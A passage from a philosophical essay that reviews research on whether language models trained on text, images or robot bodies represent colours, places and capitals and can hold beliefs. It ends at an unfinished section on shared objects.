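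GPT-3 had probably seen colour codes on web pages, so it might have remembered the answers. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole arrangement of colours, which made remembered answers wrong but preserved the relations between the words. GPT-3 still did fairly well, but it did badly when they assigned the words at random. It was apparently using the relations between the concepts, and needed only a few examples to match the words to the codes. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on colour and direction as evidence that models satisfy structural theories of representation, which require the relations among internal states to mirror those among the things represented. However, the examples were also text. GPT-3 learned to connect the word "red" with a code for red, and someone who doubts that the code is about a colour will also doubt that the word is.

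In a study published in 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues extended the comparison to six kinds of sensory judgement: pitch, loudness, timbre, consonants, colour and taste. The first four all belong to hearing, so the study covers three senses, though it is often described as covering six. The researchers gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked how similar the two were. The models' judgements correlated with people's for all six kinds, and reproduced the colour wheel and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

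The results for loudness are less surprising than those for taste. If a description gives the loudness of two sounds as numbers, a model can judge them fairly well by comparing the numbers. It can't do this for tastes, so it must have learned to judge them from what people write about food.

### Places, dates and street maps

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. With the largest model, the probes explained about 91% of the variation in the positions of places around the world, but less than half for places in New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when films and books came out.

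Li and colleagues ask whether Llama 2 should get the credit for this map. Suppose x is the data that a network receives, a(x) is the activations they produce, and g is a simple probe that finds a place's position from the activations. On their definition, the network has learned the map only if there is no equally simple function h that finds the position directly from the data, so that

h(x) = g(a(x))

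They point out that counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough map, presumably because people tend to mention nearby places together. They conclude that showing the model learned its map in this sense would take more work.

This is a fair objection to some claims about what the network has achieved. But it supports the claim that text contains a good deal of information about the world, since it implies that even word counts contain geographic information. Text can contain such information without anyone describing it. Few writers state the latitude of a town, but where people live and travel affects which towns they mention together.

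Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a successful probe can be misleading. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always suggested a possible turn, and probes could usually tell which junction a route had reached. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it contained many streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced detours, reduced one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

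The result shows that a network can make accurate predictions and yield accurate probes while representing the overall connections between places poorly. These networks learned from routes alone, so a general language model's map of New York may not be equally incoherent. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes show that Llama 2 contains information about position, but not that the model could use it to plan a journey.

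### How people and models rate words

Most of these studies examine one kind of feature at a time. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 18 features of about 4,400 English words.

The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the thing each word names is. Xu and colleagues call the seven features they used from this collection non-sensorimotor, because the questions don't mention any particular sense or part of the body. The label is a little misleading, since imagining something often means picturing it. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses, including the sense of what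 is happening inside the body, and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or legs.

The researchers had four models rate the same words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions as the human participants, but asked how much human beings experience something through smell or movement. They made this change because the models, when asked about their own experience, kept generating replies that they had no body.

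GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4's at 0.93. All four models did significantly worse on sensory and motor features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 for non-sensorimotor features and 0.35 for sensory and motor features. For GPT-4, the medians were 0.77 and 0.57.

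People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of model-feature pairs for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Features | Trained on text (GPT-3.5, PaLM) | Trained on text and images (GPT-4, Gemini) |
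|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 6 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Sensory | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Motor | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six of the sensory and motor successes.

Rating one feature at a time could hide how the features combine. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta is much more like noodles. Xu and colleagues therefore calculated how far apart every two words were on all the sensory features together, did the same for the motor and non-sensorimotor features, and compared the resulting arrangements with those of individual people. For the two GPT models, the sensory arrangement was only slightly less humanlike than the non-sensorimotor one, but the motor arrangement was much less humanlike. For Google's models, the sensory and motor arrangements were both much less humanlike than the non-sensorimotor one, with no reliable difference between them.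 The study's summary, that agreement is weakest for motor features, therefore fits the GPT models better than Google's.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations of the poor motor ratings. People may seldom describe the movements they make, which would leave little for a model to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, models might be able to learn this knowledge from language if people wrote more about movement. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it did not measure how much the training texts contained about movement.

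### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 at matching human ratings most for features that people associate with vision, such as how easily something can be imagined. How strongly a feature was associated with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the GPT models, and about 26% between PaLM and Gemini. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images brought the models' ratings closer to human ratings, and that the benefit spread to related features such as touch.

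There are several reasons to be cautious about this explanation. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images, and the companies have published little about how they trained these models, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 also came to match individual people on taste, which human raters hardly associate with vision. Marjieh and colleagues used similarity judgements and found that training GPT-4 on images didn't bring improvements specific to vision.

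The strongest reason to doubt that GPT-4 needed images comes from an extra test that Xu and colleagues mention only briefly. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as further support for the view that models struggle with sensory and motor features. But DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so the result also suggests that a model with enough text or better training can reach GPT-4's level without images, though images may well have helped GPT-4.

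*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert in which further training on part of the Lancaster ratings, using only words and numbers and no images, substantially improved models' ratings. The models may already have had much of the information and learned how to use the scale, or the ratings may have given them new information from people with senses.

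In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the 2025 study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that the study shows the value of visual input. But they ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language itself, since the boundary between linguistic and sensory knowledge blurs if language already contains much of what the senses provide. They propose comparing models that also learn from sounds or smells to find out which senses add anything beyond language and vision.

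### Results from newer models

Most of the models in the 2025 study date from 2023. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales covering colour, sound and the rater's own movement, as well as emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76 on average, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The researchers examined two small models from Google's Gemma family more closely and found that the sensory ratings were still the weakest.

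The models did much worse when they had to come up with features themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties of each. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into categories such as sensory and motor properties, emotions and inner states, and verbal associations, and measured whether models and people used the same categories for the same words. The best correlation was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. They gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states.

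Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more training on text will close this gap. However, their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of text, because Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 also process images. If a lack of experience causes the gap, processing images has not removed it. Alternatively, the gap may exist because the task calls for answers that an assistant has little reason to give. People answer partly from personal experience, such as a favourite concert, which a model doesn't have. The nouns were also all abstract, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge of perceptible things than the ratings are.

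The researchers examined the two Gemma models' activations with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Some of these features tracked people's sensory ratings more closely than the models' own ratings did. In the smaller model, fixing one such feature at a high value increased the share of sensory and motor properties in its answers by about 5%, which is some evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. A low score on a rating task therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, because the model may have it but not use it when answering.

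### What agreement with people can show

A model that agrees with people about smells may have learned only what people say about smells. The reworded question in the 2025 study asks how much human beings experience flowers by smelling them, and someone who had never smelled anything could learn the correct answer from other people. High agreement is therefore evidence of knowledge about human senses, but no evidence that the model has any sensory experience.

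Models seem to do more than repeat what they have read. The Glasgow and Lancaster ratings were public before the companies trained these models, so the models might have memorised them, but then the sensory ratings should have matched about as well as the others, and they didn't. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. They studied sentences about events that were likely, unlikely, impossible or nonsensical, such as chilling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire or with yesterday. They averaged the differences between a model's activations for two kinds of sentence to find a direction in its activity. In models with at least two billion weights, such directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and often much better. These models therefore apparently distinguish impossible events from ones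 that people just seldom mention. Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing the activity along these directions changes what a model writes.

Models still get their information from what people have written, but so does a blind person who learns that blue is associated with cold. If learning from testimony means that a model has no knowledge of colour, it is hard to see why the blind person should have any. The difference between them must lie elsewhere, perhaps in her other senses or in whether the model has beliefs at all. Models also learn from far more text than a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 learned from as much text as a person could read in 20,000 years. So research on models can show how much sensory information text contains, but not how much of it a person could extract in a lifetime.

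Whether these results count against sensory grounding depends on what one thinks the senses contribute. Chalmers separates three strands of sensing, and the colour studies are relevant to one of them, picture-like representation, because a model whose internal distances follow the visible differences between colours has something in common with a picture or a map. This might even count as sensory on his generous definition, which requires only one strand. The results won't persuade those who think that fully grasping RED requires having seen red, because Mary could have drawn a perfect colour wheel before she left her room.

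*Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if text-trained models and grounded ones have no measurable differences in their concepts, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This argument is reasonable for explaining what people say and do, but less convincing about experience, which might be absent without affecting any rating. At present there are measurable differences, and those in motor ratings fit Browning and LeCun's point about practical skills that language doesn't express. But ratings measure skill poorly even in people, since someone can report accurately that swimming involves the arms and legs and still be unable to swim.

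## What training goals, images and robot bodies add

A text-only model asked for the capital of Poland will answer "Warsaw". Its internal state as it produces that answer differs from its state when the question is about China. The first state might represent Warsaw as the capital of Poland, or only that "Warsaw" is a likely next word.

Many philosophers hold that a state represents a thing only if the state carries information about the thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and the state can be wrong. Language models can easily meet the first condition. If researchers can tell from a model's activations which city is the capital of each country, the activations carry information about capitals.

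Testing the second condition takes an experiment. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams describes one that Jack Merullo and colleagues published in 2024. They showed a language model the question about France with its answer, and then asked it about Poland. In certain layers the network added a particular vector, which we can call c, to its activations. Without this step it would have answered "Poland":

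Poland + c → Warsaw

The researchers then added c while the model was processing other prompts. This could make the model name Beijing where it would have named China, or Mogadishu where it would have named Somalia. The method was unreliable. It had no effect in 37% of cases, and it often made the right city more probable without making it the answer. But the cases where it worked showed that this step from country to capital affects what the model writes.

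Whether the state meets the third condition depends on what the model is supposed to do. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, at first, few people have heard. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is right if the task is to give the most probable next word, because most people still write "Warsaw". The first two conditions don't settle which standard applies to the model, and many philosophers look for that standard in how engineers trained it.

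### Five kinds of grounding

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière restate Harnad's problem for neural networks. The programs Harnad criticised manipulated symbols as arbitrary as the words in his Chinese dictionary. A language model computes with vectors, which are less arbitrary because words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. But a list of numbers that summarises how people use "coconut" isn't obviously any more connected to coconuts than the word is. The vector grounding problem is to explain how such numbers could be about anything independently of how people interpret them.

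Coelho Mollo and Millière think writers on this problem often confuse five things that "grounding" can mean:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word or internal state to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory and motor representations in the same system | "Football" and representations of kicking a ball and hearing it |
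| Relational | Other words or concepts | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes it to mean | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | A store of information | A medical program that looks up symptoms in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects a representation to the world, because the other four kinds connect it to further representations. If the concept of a football is linked to a stored image of a pitch, we still have to explain what makes the image about a pitch. A network of words has a similar problem. Many different networks could be equally coherent, so something outside them must determine which one fits our world. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", which may need only the right relations to other words.

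Their claim is only about representation. They compare a model's states to nerve cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges in a scene without understanding edges.

### What next-token prediction selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that people's writing can supply the causal connection that referential grounding requires, much as testimony lets people who have never been near enriched uranium think about it. Grounding also requires the model's internal state to have gained a function through learning or selection, a harder requirement to meet. They distinguish a model's proximate function, the job it does directly, from its ultimate functions, the further jobs it does by doing the first. During pretraining, the proximate function is to predict the next token. A model with only this function fails only when it predicts the wrong token, so facts about Poland cannot make its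 answer wrong.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that a language model can't represent the concrete things that language describes because it performs only linguistic tasks, though he allowed that a chatbot might perform tasks that concern the world.

Williams explains why pretraining seems to support the sceptic. Following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, he suggests that we can identify a system's task by asking which outcomes caused it to keep behaving as it does. One such outcome for a frog was getting food, and for a model in pretraining it was matching the next token in the training text. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" in such sentences does well, so pretraining doesn't discourage the mistake.

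Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model that has learned some physics should be better at predicting the next word of a physics textbook. Training that rewards good predictions would then also favour states that keep track of physical facts. Millière and Buckner make a related point about the "redescription fallacy", their term for concluding that because engineers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. The training objective explains how the system developed without fully describing what it does.

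An experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues in 2024 gives this reply some support. They trained networks on sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. Each hidden state made some symbols more likely than others and led to other hidden states with certain probabilities. The networks received only the symbols, but their activations came to encode

P(hidden state | symbols so far)

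which is what an ideal predictor would keep track of. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the activations contained information about symbols further ahead than the next one. So training on prediction can produce states that track the unseen source of the data.

Ordinary text, however, is written by people, so a model needs to track what they believe to predict their words. Their beliefs match the facts only where writers are mostly right. In the Kraków case, a model that tracked the real capital would predict the text worse than one that tracked public opinion. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply is therefore most convincing about things people rarely get wrong, such as whether ice is cold.

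Even so, a model might do best by tracking both. Williams considers a prompt that calls for text in the style of someone bad at geography. A model could start from the real capital and then alter its answer to suit the character. The function of the first step would be to get the capital right, even though the final output would be false and still be a successful prediction. Williams doesn't claim that base models work like this. A model might instead go directly from the names of countries to the words that usually accompany them, and we can't tell from its training objective which method it uses.

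Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, provides some indirect evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that separate, language-specific parts of the model produce the final wording. Such a feature can't be just a record of which English words go together, but it might still record a pattern of use that all three languages share. The model has also had post-training, so the finding doesn't show what pretraining can do by itself.

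### Learning from people's judgements

People's rankings of answers in post-training give a model a different kind of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, some prompts are factual questions with one true answer, and honesty is one of the standards for ranking the answers. A second network, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict how people would rank any answer. Engineers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

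Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training a language model by scoring its answers gives it an ultimate function that concerns the world. True answers tend to score higher, so the model learns to produce certain answers partly because of how things are. On this account, the model has the function of producing true statements, and it fails to perform that function when it produces a false one. It can have this function without being accurate. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator, and those reactions still misrepresent the situation.

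Williams similarly concludes that pretraining penalizes a false answer only if it is also improbable, while training on human feedback can penalize an answer for being false. After this second kind of training, "Warsaw" would be a mistake if Poland moved its capital, even if most people kept writing that Warsaw was the capital.

One objection is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will strengthen that answer, and one could say that the model's real function is to please the raters. This seems right for questions on which raters are usually mistaken or don't check. But where they check an answer against an atlas, its truth helps to explain why they prefer it. Children also learn from adults who can reward only what they believe, and a teacher's mistaken corrections don't show that a pupil's beliefs are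 about the teacher's opinions rather than geography.

Another difficulty is that this argument concerns the model's answers as a whole, while our question was about a particular internal state. The state that tracks capitals probably developed in pretraining, before anyone rated an answer. A defender can reply that a trait may gain a function when selection preserves it, even if it first appeared for another reason. Feathers, on a common view, first helped keep animals warm and later helped them fly. If human feedback preserves the step from Poland to Warsaw because it leads to true answers, the step has gained the function of producing true answers. But the defender has to show this for each state, since feedback could also leave a state unchanged because that state made no difference to the ratings.

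Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that a model can acquire such functions without human ratings. A prompt that pairs colour names with colour codes, as in Patel and Pavlick's experiments, sets a task at which the model can succeed or fail. The model's weights don't change, so any function it acquires this way lasts only as long as the conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a network such as Othello-GPT, which is trained on records of games, may acquire the function of predicting legal moves. This second suggestion relies on the same idea as Goldstein and Levinstein's reply. If learning the rules of a game is the best way to predict a list of moves, and this gives the network a function that concerns the board, then learning facts about cities could presumably give a network a function that concerns cities.

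### Finding out which structure a model exploits

The internal states of models trained on text partly match the real arrangement of cities and colours. Williams asks when such a match amounts to representation. Nearly any structure matches some other structure, so the match could be a coincidence, or it could be a by-product of another match. If a model's states match how people use colour words, and that usage matches the colours themselves, then the states will match the colours too, even if the model exploits only the match with the words.

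He thinks a match counts only if the system exploits it, which requires two things. First, processing in the system must respond to the internal relations that match. Nerve cells differ slightly in colour, and these differences might happen to match some relation in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours of its own cells. Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

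Rats provide a case that seems to meet both requirements. Each "place cell" in the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite one another. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. This works because the connections match the layout of the surroundings.

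For language models, Williams proposes an experiment that sets the two possible matches against each other. Researchers would alter the arrangement of a model's states in one of two ways:

1. They bring it closer to the real relation between countries and capitals.
2. They bring it closer to the relation between countries and the cities that people most often mention with them.

These arrangements differ for countries like Australia and Nigeria, which people may mention more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. If the first change improves the model's performance more than the second, the model was probably using the match with the world. How researchers should measure performance depends on how the model was trained. They should check whether a base model's predictions become more probable continuations of the text, and whether a model trained on human feedback gives true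 answers more often.

A 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this. They used probes to find directions in two language models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved the activations along them. Moving a city's activations away from its correct position made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving them towards the correct position helped only slightly. Williams points out that both models had only been pretrained, so truth was the wrong measure of their success. He also notes that the researchers did not test the rival arrangement based on word use. The results show that the models use something that corresponds to location, but do not establish whether its function is to correspond to location or to patterns in text.

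### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that giving the model a camera would avoid these difficulties. They hold that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and they support the claim with an imaginary device called a sensorigraph, a brain implant that records everything a person senses and does. In their thought experiment, millions of people have one from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next five seconds from what came before. This network would link the word "football" with sights, sounds and movements, but it would never have seen or kicked anything. Like a language model, it would learn from records of people's contact with the world, and its training would reward it only for predicting the next part of a record.

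Most people will feel that this network is closer to the world than a language model is, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is a difference of degree. They agree that the recordings contain far more information about what causes what, and they expect the network would even speak better.

Their real example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for captions, trained together so that an image's vector is close to the vector for its own caption and far from those for other captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see nothing in this training that would give CLIP a function concerning the world, so they conclude that it lacks referential grounding even though some text-only models have it.

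This conclusion seems too strong. A caption normally fits a photograph because it describes what was in front of the camera. If a model can learn the rules of Othello as a means of predicting moves, it can learn to recognise dogs as a means of matching pictures with captions, and the training would then favour states that track dogs. CLIP shows that adding images doesn't remove the need for a function, but the reasons for thinking that text-only training can supply one apply at least as well to training with images.

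The same question about what training rewards applies to robots. In SayCan, a Google project from 2022, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into a list of steps, and a robot carries them out. Engineers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded. If the robot drops the apple, nothing in the model changes, so the body contributes nothing to what the model's states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model outputs goals, which succeed if the world comes to match them, rather than statements, which succeed if they match the world. It is unclear whether achieving goals could make a model's states represent facts.

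A 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues used feedback differently. Their system explored a virtual room and received the name of each unfamiliar object it looked at, for example "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the objects, gave the system instructions such as "pick up a dax", and rewarded it when it picked up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this system's states refer to objects in its virtual world.

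Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad's remedy links symbols only to further representations inside the system. But Harnad's category detectors learn from feedback on whether they have named things correctly, much as the system in the virtual room did, and this feedback could give the detectors the function that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. Harnad's followers can therefore accept that a sensor is not sufficient by itself and still insist that one is necessary. They then have to explain why feedback on a spoken or written answer, from someone who has seen the thing, could not provide the same function without a sensor.

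Yann LeCun objects to text-only models on different grounds, arguing that language expresses only a small part of what people know. His objection concerns how much a model knows, more than whether its states are about anything. He and those who think text-only models can represent things could both be right, since such a model might represent apples and still know much less about handling them than a child does.

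### An image and its translation into text

Chalmers raises a puzzle about what images could add. Consider a picture of only four squares, in which 0 stands for black and 255 for white:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 255 |
| Bottom | 255 | 0 |

An image file stores these numbers. A text file could list the same numbers, or say that the top left square is black, the top right one is white, and so on. Both files are strings of binary digits, and a capable model can easily translate between them. It seems odd that such a small difference between files could give a model sensory concepts that a text-only model lacks, although it is natural to think that processing images might do so. The puzzle does not arise for people, because the human brain processes images and language very differently.

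Chalmers considers three answers:

- Neither kind of model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts.
- Text-only models can have them too, at least while they process a suitable text version of an image.
- Only multimodal models can have them, because images and text play different roles in those systems.

He tentatively prefers the second. Text-only models may handle text versions of images so well that we could count this as a kind of sensing, and it may be unclear whether to call it seeing, reading or reasoning.

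The third answer deserves more weight than he gives it, because multimodal systems don't all process images and text in the same way. Google's PaLM-E joins a language model to a separate network that had learned only from images. Goldstein and Levinstein describe GPT-4o and Gemini as using one network for both, which represents the word "cat" and a picture of a cat in the same vector space. If whether an input is sensory depends on how the system processes it, the answer might differ between these designs, and we couldn't find it by comparing the files.

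A text-only model that reads the puzzle's list of numbers might well form a picture-like representation of the four squares, since the list gives their arrangement, but that wouldn't show that it experiences black and white. The same doubt applies to a model with a camera, so someone who thinks the concept RED requires the experience of red has no reason yet to credit either kind of model with a full grasp of it.

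### Whether images improve performance on text

When GPT-4 came out in 2023, OpenAI gave standardised tests, including exams for law school, to a text-only version and to a version that also processed images. Chalmers reports that their scores were usually equal or very similar, with the multimodal version sometimes slightly ahead. He suggests that the training images had supplied some facts that were missing from the text. He argues that if two powerful models had the same information, one partly as images and the other entirely as text, they should do equally well on questions in words.

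This comparison is now of mainly historical interest. It covered only OpenAI's models, and the company did not explain how it had built either version. The later studies by Xu, Chlapanis and their colleagues also cannot show how much images contribute, because neither compared two models that differed only in their training on images.

Other research suggests that adding images to a large amount of text may provide little new structure, because text and images may lead networks to arrange their vectors in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2023 study that compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images. The researchers could convert the vectors of one kind of model into those of the other with a simple linear calculation, and the larger the models were, the more closely their arrangements matched. In another study from that year, researchers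 fed an image network's vectors into a language model through a similar calculation, and this was often enough to get accurate captions.

Training on images can also be a poor way to learn language. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence that systems trained like CLIP learn much less about sentence structure than text-only models. A model can match most captions to their pictures without using word order, because it rarely has to distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

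The evidence about movement is more limited. Chalmers reports that engineers can adapt a text-only model's representations to control a body with surprisingly little further training. He takes this to mean that knowing facts about an action and knowing how to perform it are closely connected in these systems. But his evidence concerns how text helps a robot. It doesn't show whether practice with a robot would improve a model's answers to written questions or correct its inaccurate ratings of hand and leg movements.

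### What current systems take in and do

Fewer and fewer products fit the sceptic's premise that language models lack sensory capacities. In their 2026 survey of the evidence, Goldstein and Levinstein mention GPT-4o and Gemini, which take in images as well as text. PaLM-E controls a robot arm that can find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up on request, and Google has since developed similar models called Gemini Robotics. Coding agents use text editors, web browsers and file systems, and they can write a program, test it and revise it when the tests fail.

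For this reason Goldstein and Levinstein call the argument from sensory grounding fragile. Even if it succeeds against text-only models, it may not apply to the systems that people use. They add that models with and without vision have essentially the same design, so the design can't be what prevents a text-only model from representing things. This point has little force against Bender and Koller, who objected to the training data rather than the design.

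How far cameras undermine the premise depends on what "sensing" means. If it means receiving input from outside that isn't language, the premise is false of any model that processes photographs. If it means having a picture-like format, image files don't clearly provide one, since they are normally digital, as Chalmers observes. If it means having sensory experience, a camera doesn't settle the question, because we don't know whether any of these models has experiences.

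A coding agent can have contact with the world without a camera. When it runs a program and gets back an error message, the message is text, but nobody wrote it to describe what had happened. The agent's own action caused the message, which carries information about a file that may have existed for only a few seconds. The agent is therefore not learning about its file the way one learns about coconuts from other people's descriptions, so any problem with learning that way doesn't apply here. If its engineers also train it on whether its programs work, its states could acquire the function of tracking what the programs do. A mistake about the file would then count as a mistake by any of the standards considered here.

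## Which theories of belief require sensory contact

Suppose a user asks a text-only version of ChatGPT for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra", and gives the same answer when she rephrases the question or suggests Sydney. She tells a friend, "ChatGPT believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia." Whether she is right depends partly on what beliefs are, and philosophers have several theories about that. On each theory, we can ask whether the model's lack of senses makes her claim false.

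### Belief as a stored representation

Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the role of a belief, which roughly means that the system uses the state as information when it reasons and acts. A desire with the same content plays a different role. Someone who wants Canberra to be Australia's capital might campaign for it, while someone who believes that it is will send letters for the government there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism.

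A lack of senses could keep a language model from believing that Canberra is the capital of Australia in two ways. First, the model's states might not be about Canberra, although most theories of content don't require the thinker's own senses, and other people's writing may provide the causal link. Second, those states might not play the right role, because philosophers often describe beliefs as states that perception causes and that combine with desires to cause action. Perception plausibly has to cause the belief that it is raining, but this is much less plausible for the belief about Canberra, which most people who hold it learned from a teacher or a book. A representationalist could still insist that a system needs some perceptual beliefs before it can have any others, but she would need an argument for that.

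Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's beliefs might be in its weights and activations. The weights could store a standing representation of a country's capital, as a sleeping person's brain does, and the activations could contain a momentary one when someone asks about it. They think representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model. But they don't think anyone has yet shown that a model's representations play the role of beliefs.

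### Belief as a disposition

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is being disposed to behave, and perhaps to think and feel, in certain ways. On Robert Stalnaker's version, a person believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants to visit the Australian parliament and buys a ticket to Canberra acts in a way that will satisfy her desire if Canberra is the capital. This definition doesn't mention the senses.

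A text-only chatbot can't travel, but it can correct someone who says Sydney is Australia's capital, or plan a trip for a tourist who wants to see the parliament. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that people now do a great deal by writing text, and they see no reason why a person who could act only through text would lack beliefs. Verbal dispositions therefore seem to be enough for belief, provided they include using the information as well as repeating it.

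It is hard to tell from ChatGPT's answers what it believes, because we don't know what it wants. If it wants to tell users the truth, answering "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia is evidence that it believes Canberra is the capital, but if it wants to produce what people usually write, the same answer is evidence only that it believes people usually write "Canberra". To find out which it wants, we would have to see what it does when the truth differs from what people usually write. Giving it a camera wouldn't help, because a system with a camera could have either desire.

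Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case is clearer for language agents, which combine a language model with a program that records observations and makes plans. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent received written descriptions of its surroundings, stored them in a file, and used the language model to plan its day. The researchers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

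Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that a language agent believes something when a sentence with that content is in its file, because the program makes the agent act on such sentences. They conclude that all viable theories that define belief by behaviour and reasoning, without mentioning conscious experience, imply that language agents have beliefs. The agents in Smallville received only text, so on these theories an agent can have beliefs without any sensory input besides text. They accept that some of these theories also imply that much simpler systems have beliefs, if those systems respond to changes in ways that promote their goals, and some readers will see this as a reason to reject those theories.

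### Belief as the best interpretation

According to interpretationists, a system has beliefs if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett held that any system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain his view, attributing beliefs must also explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does, which is how he avoids counting thermometers as believers. ChatGPT may well meet this condition. Nobody could work out its answers by hand from its weights, but someone who assumes it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia can predict how it will answer many different questions.

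Donald Davidson's interpretationism is more demanding. In his essay *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values*, he argues that we can understand a speaker only if we find her mostly consistent and, in our view, mostly right. If someone sincerely says that pollux is a dread disease and castor is its cure, we also take her to believe that at least one disease is curable. If she had no true beliefs about what a disease is, we would have no reason to suppose that she was thinking about diseases. ChatGPT does well by this standard, since it can also explain what a capital is and what happens in the Australian parliament.

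But when an interpreter doesn't yet understand any of a speaker's words, Davidson has her start instead with what causes the speaker's beliefs. He thinks a belief that a dog is present is partly a belief about a dog because the presence and absence of dogs make it come and go. The interpreter first assumes that whatever causes a belief in the speaker would cause the same belief in her. She can later allow for darkness, poor eyesight or unusual opinions. This method works only if she and the speaker can both respond to the same things.

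### Two speakers and a shared object

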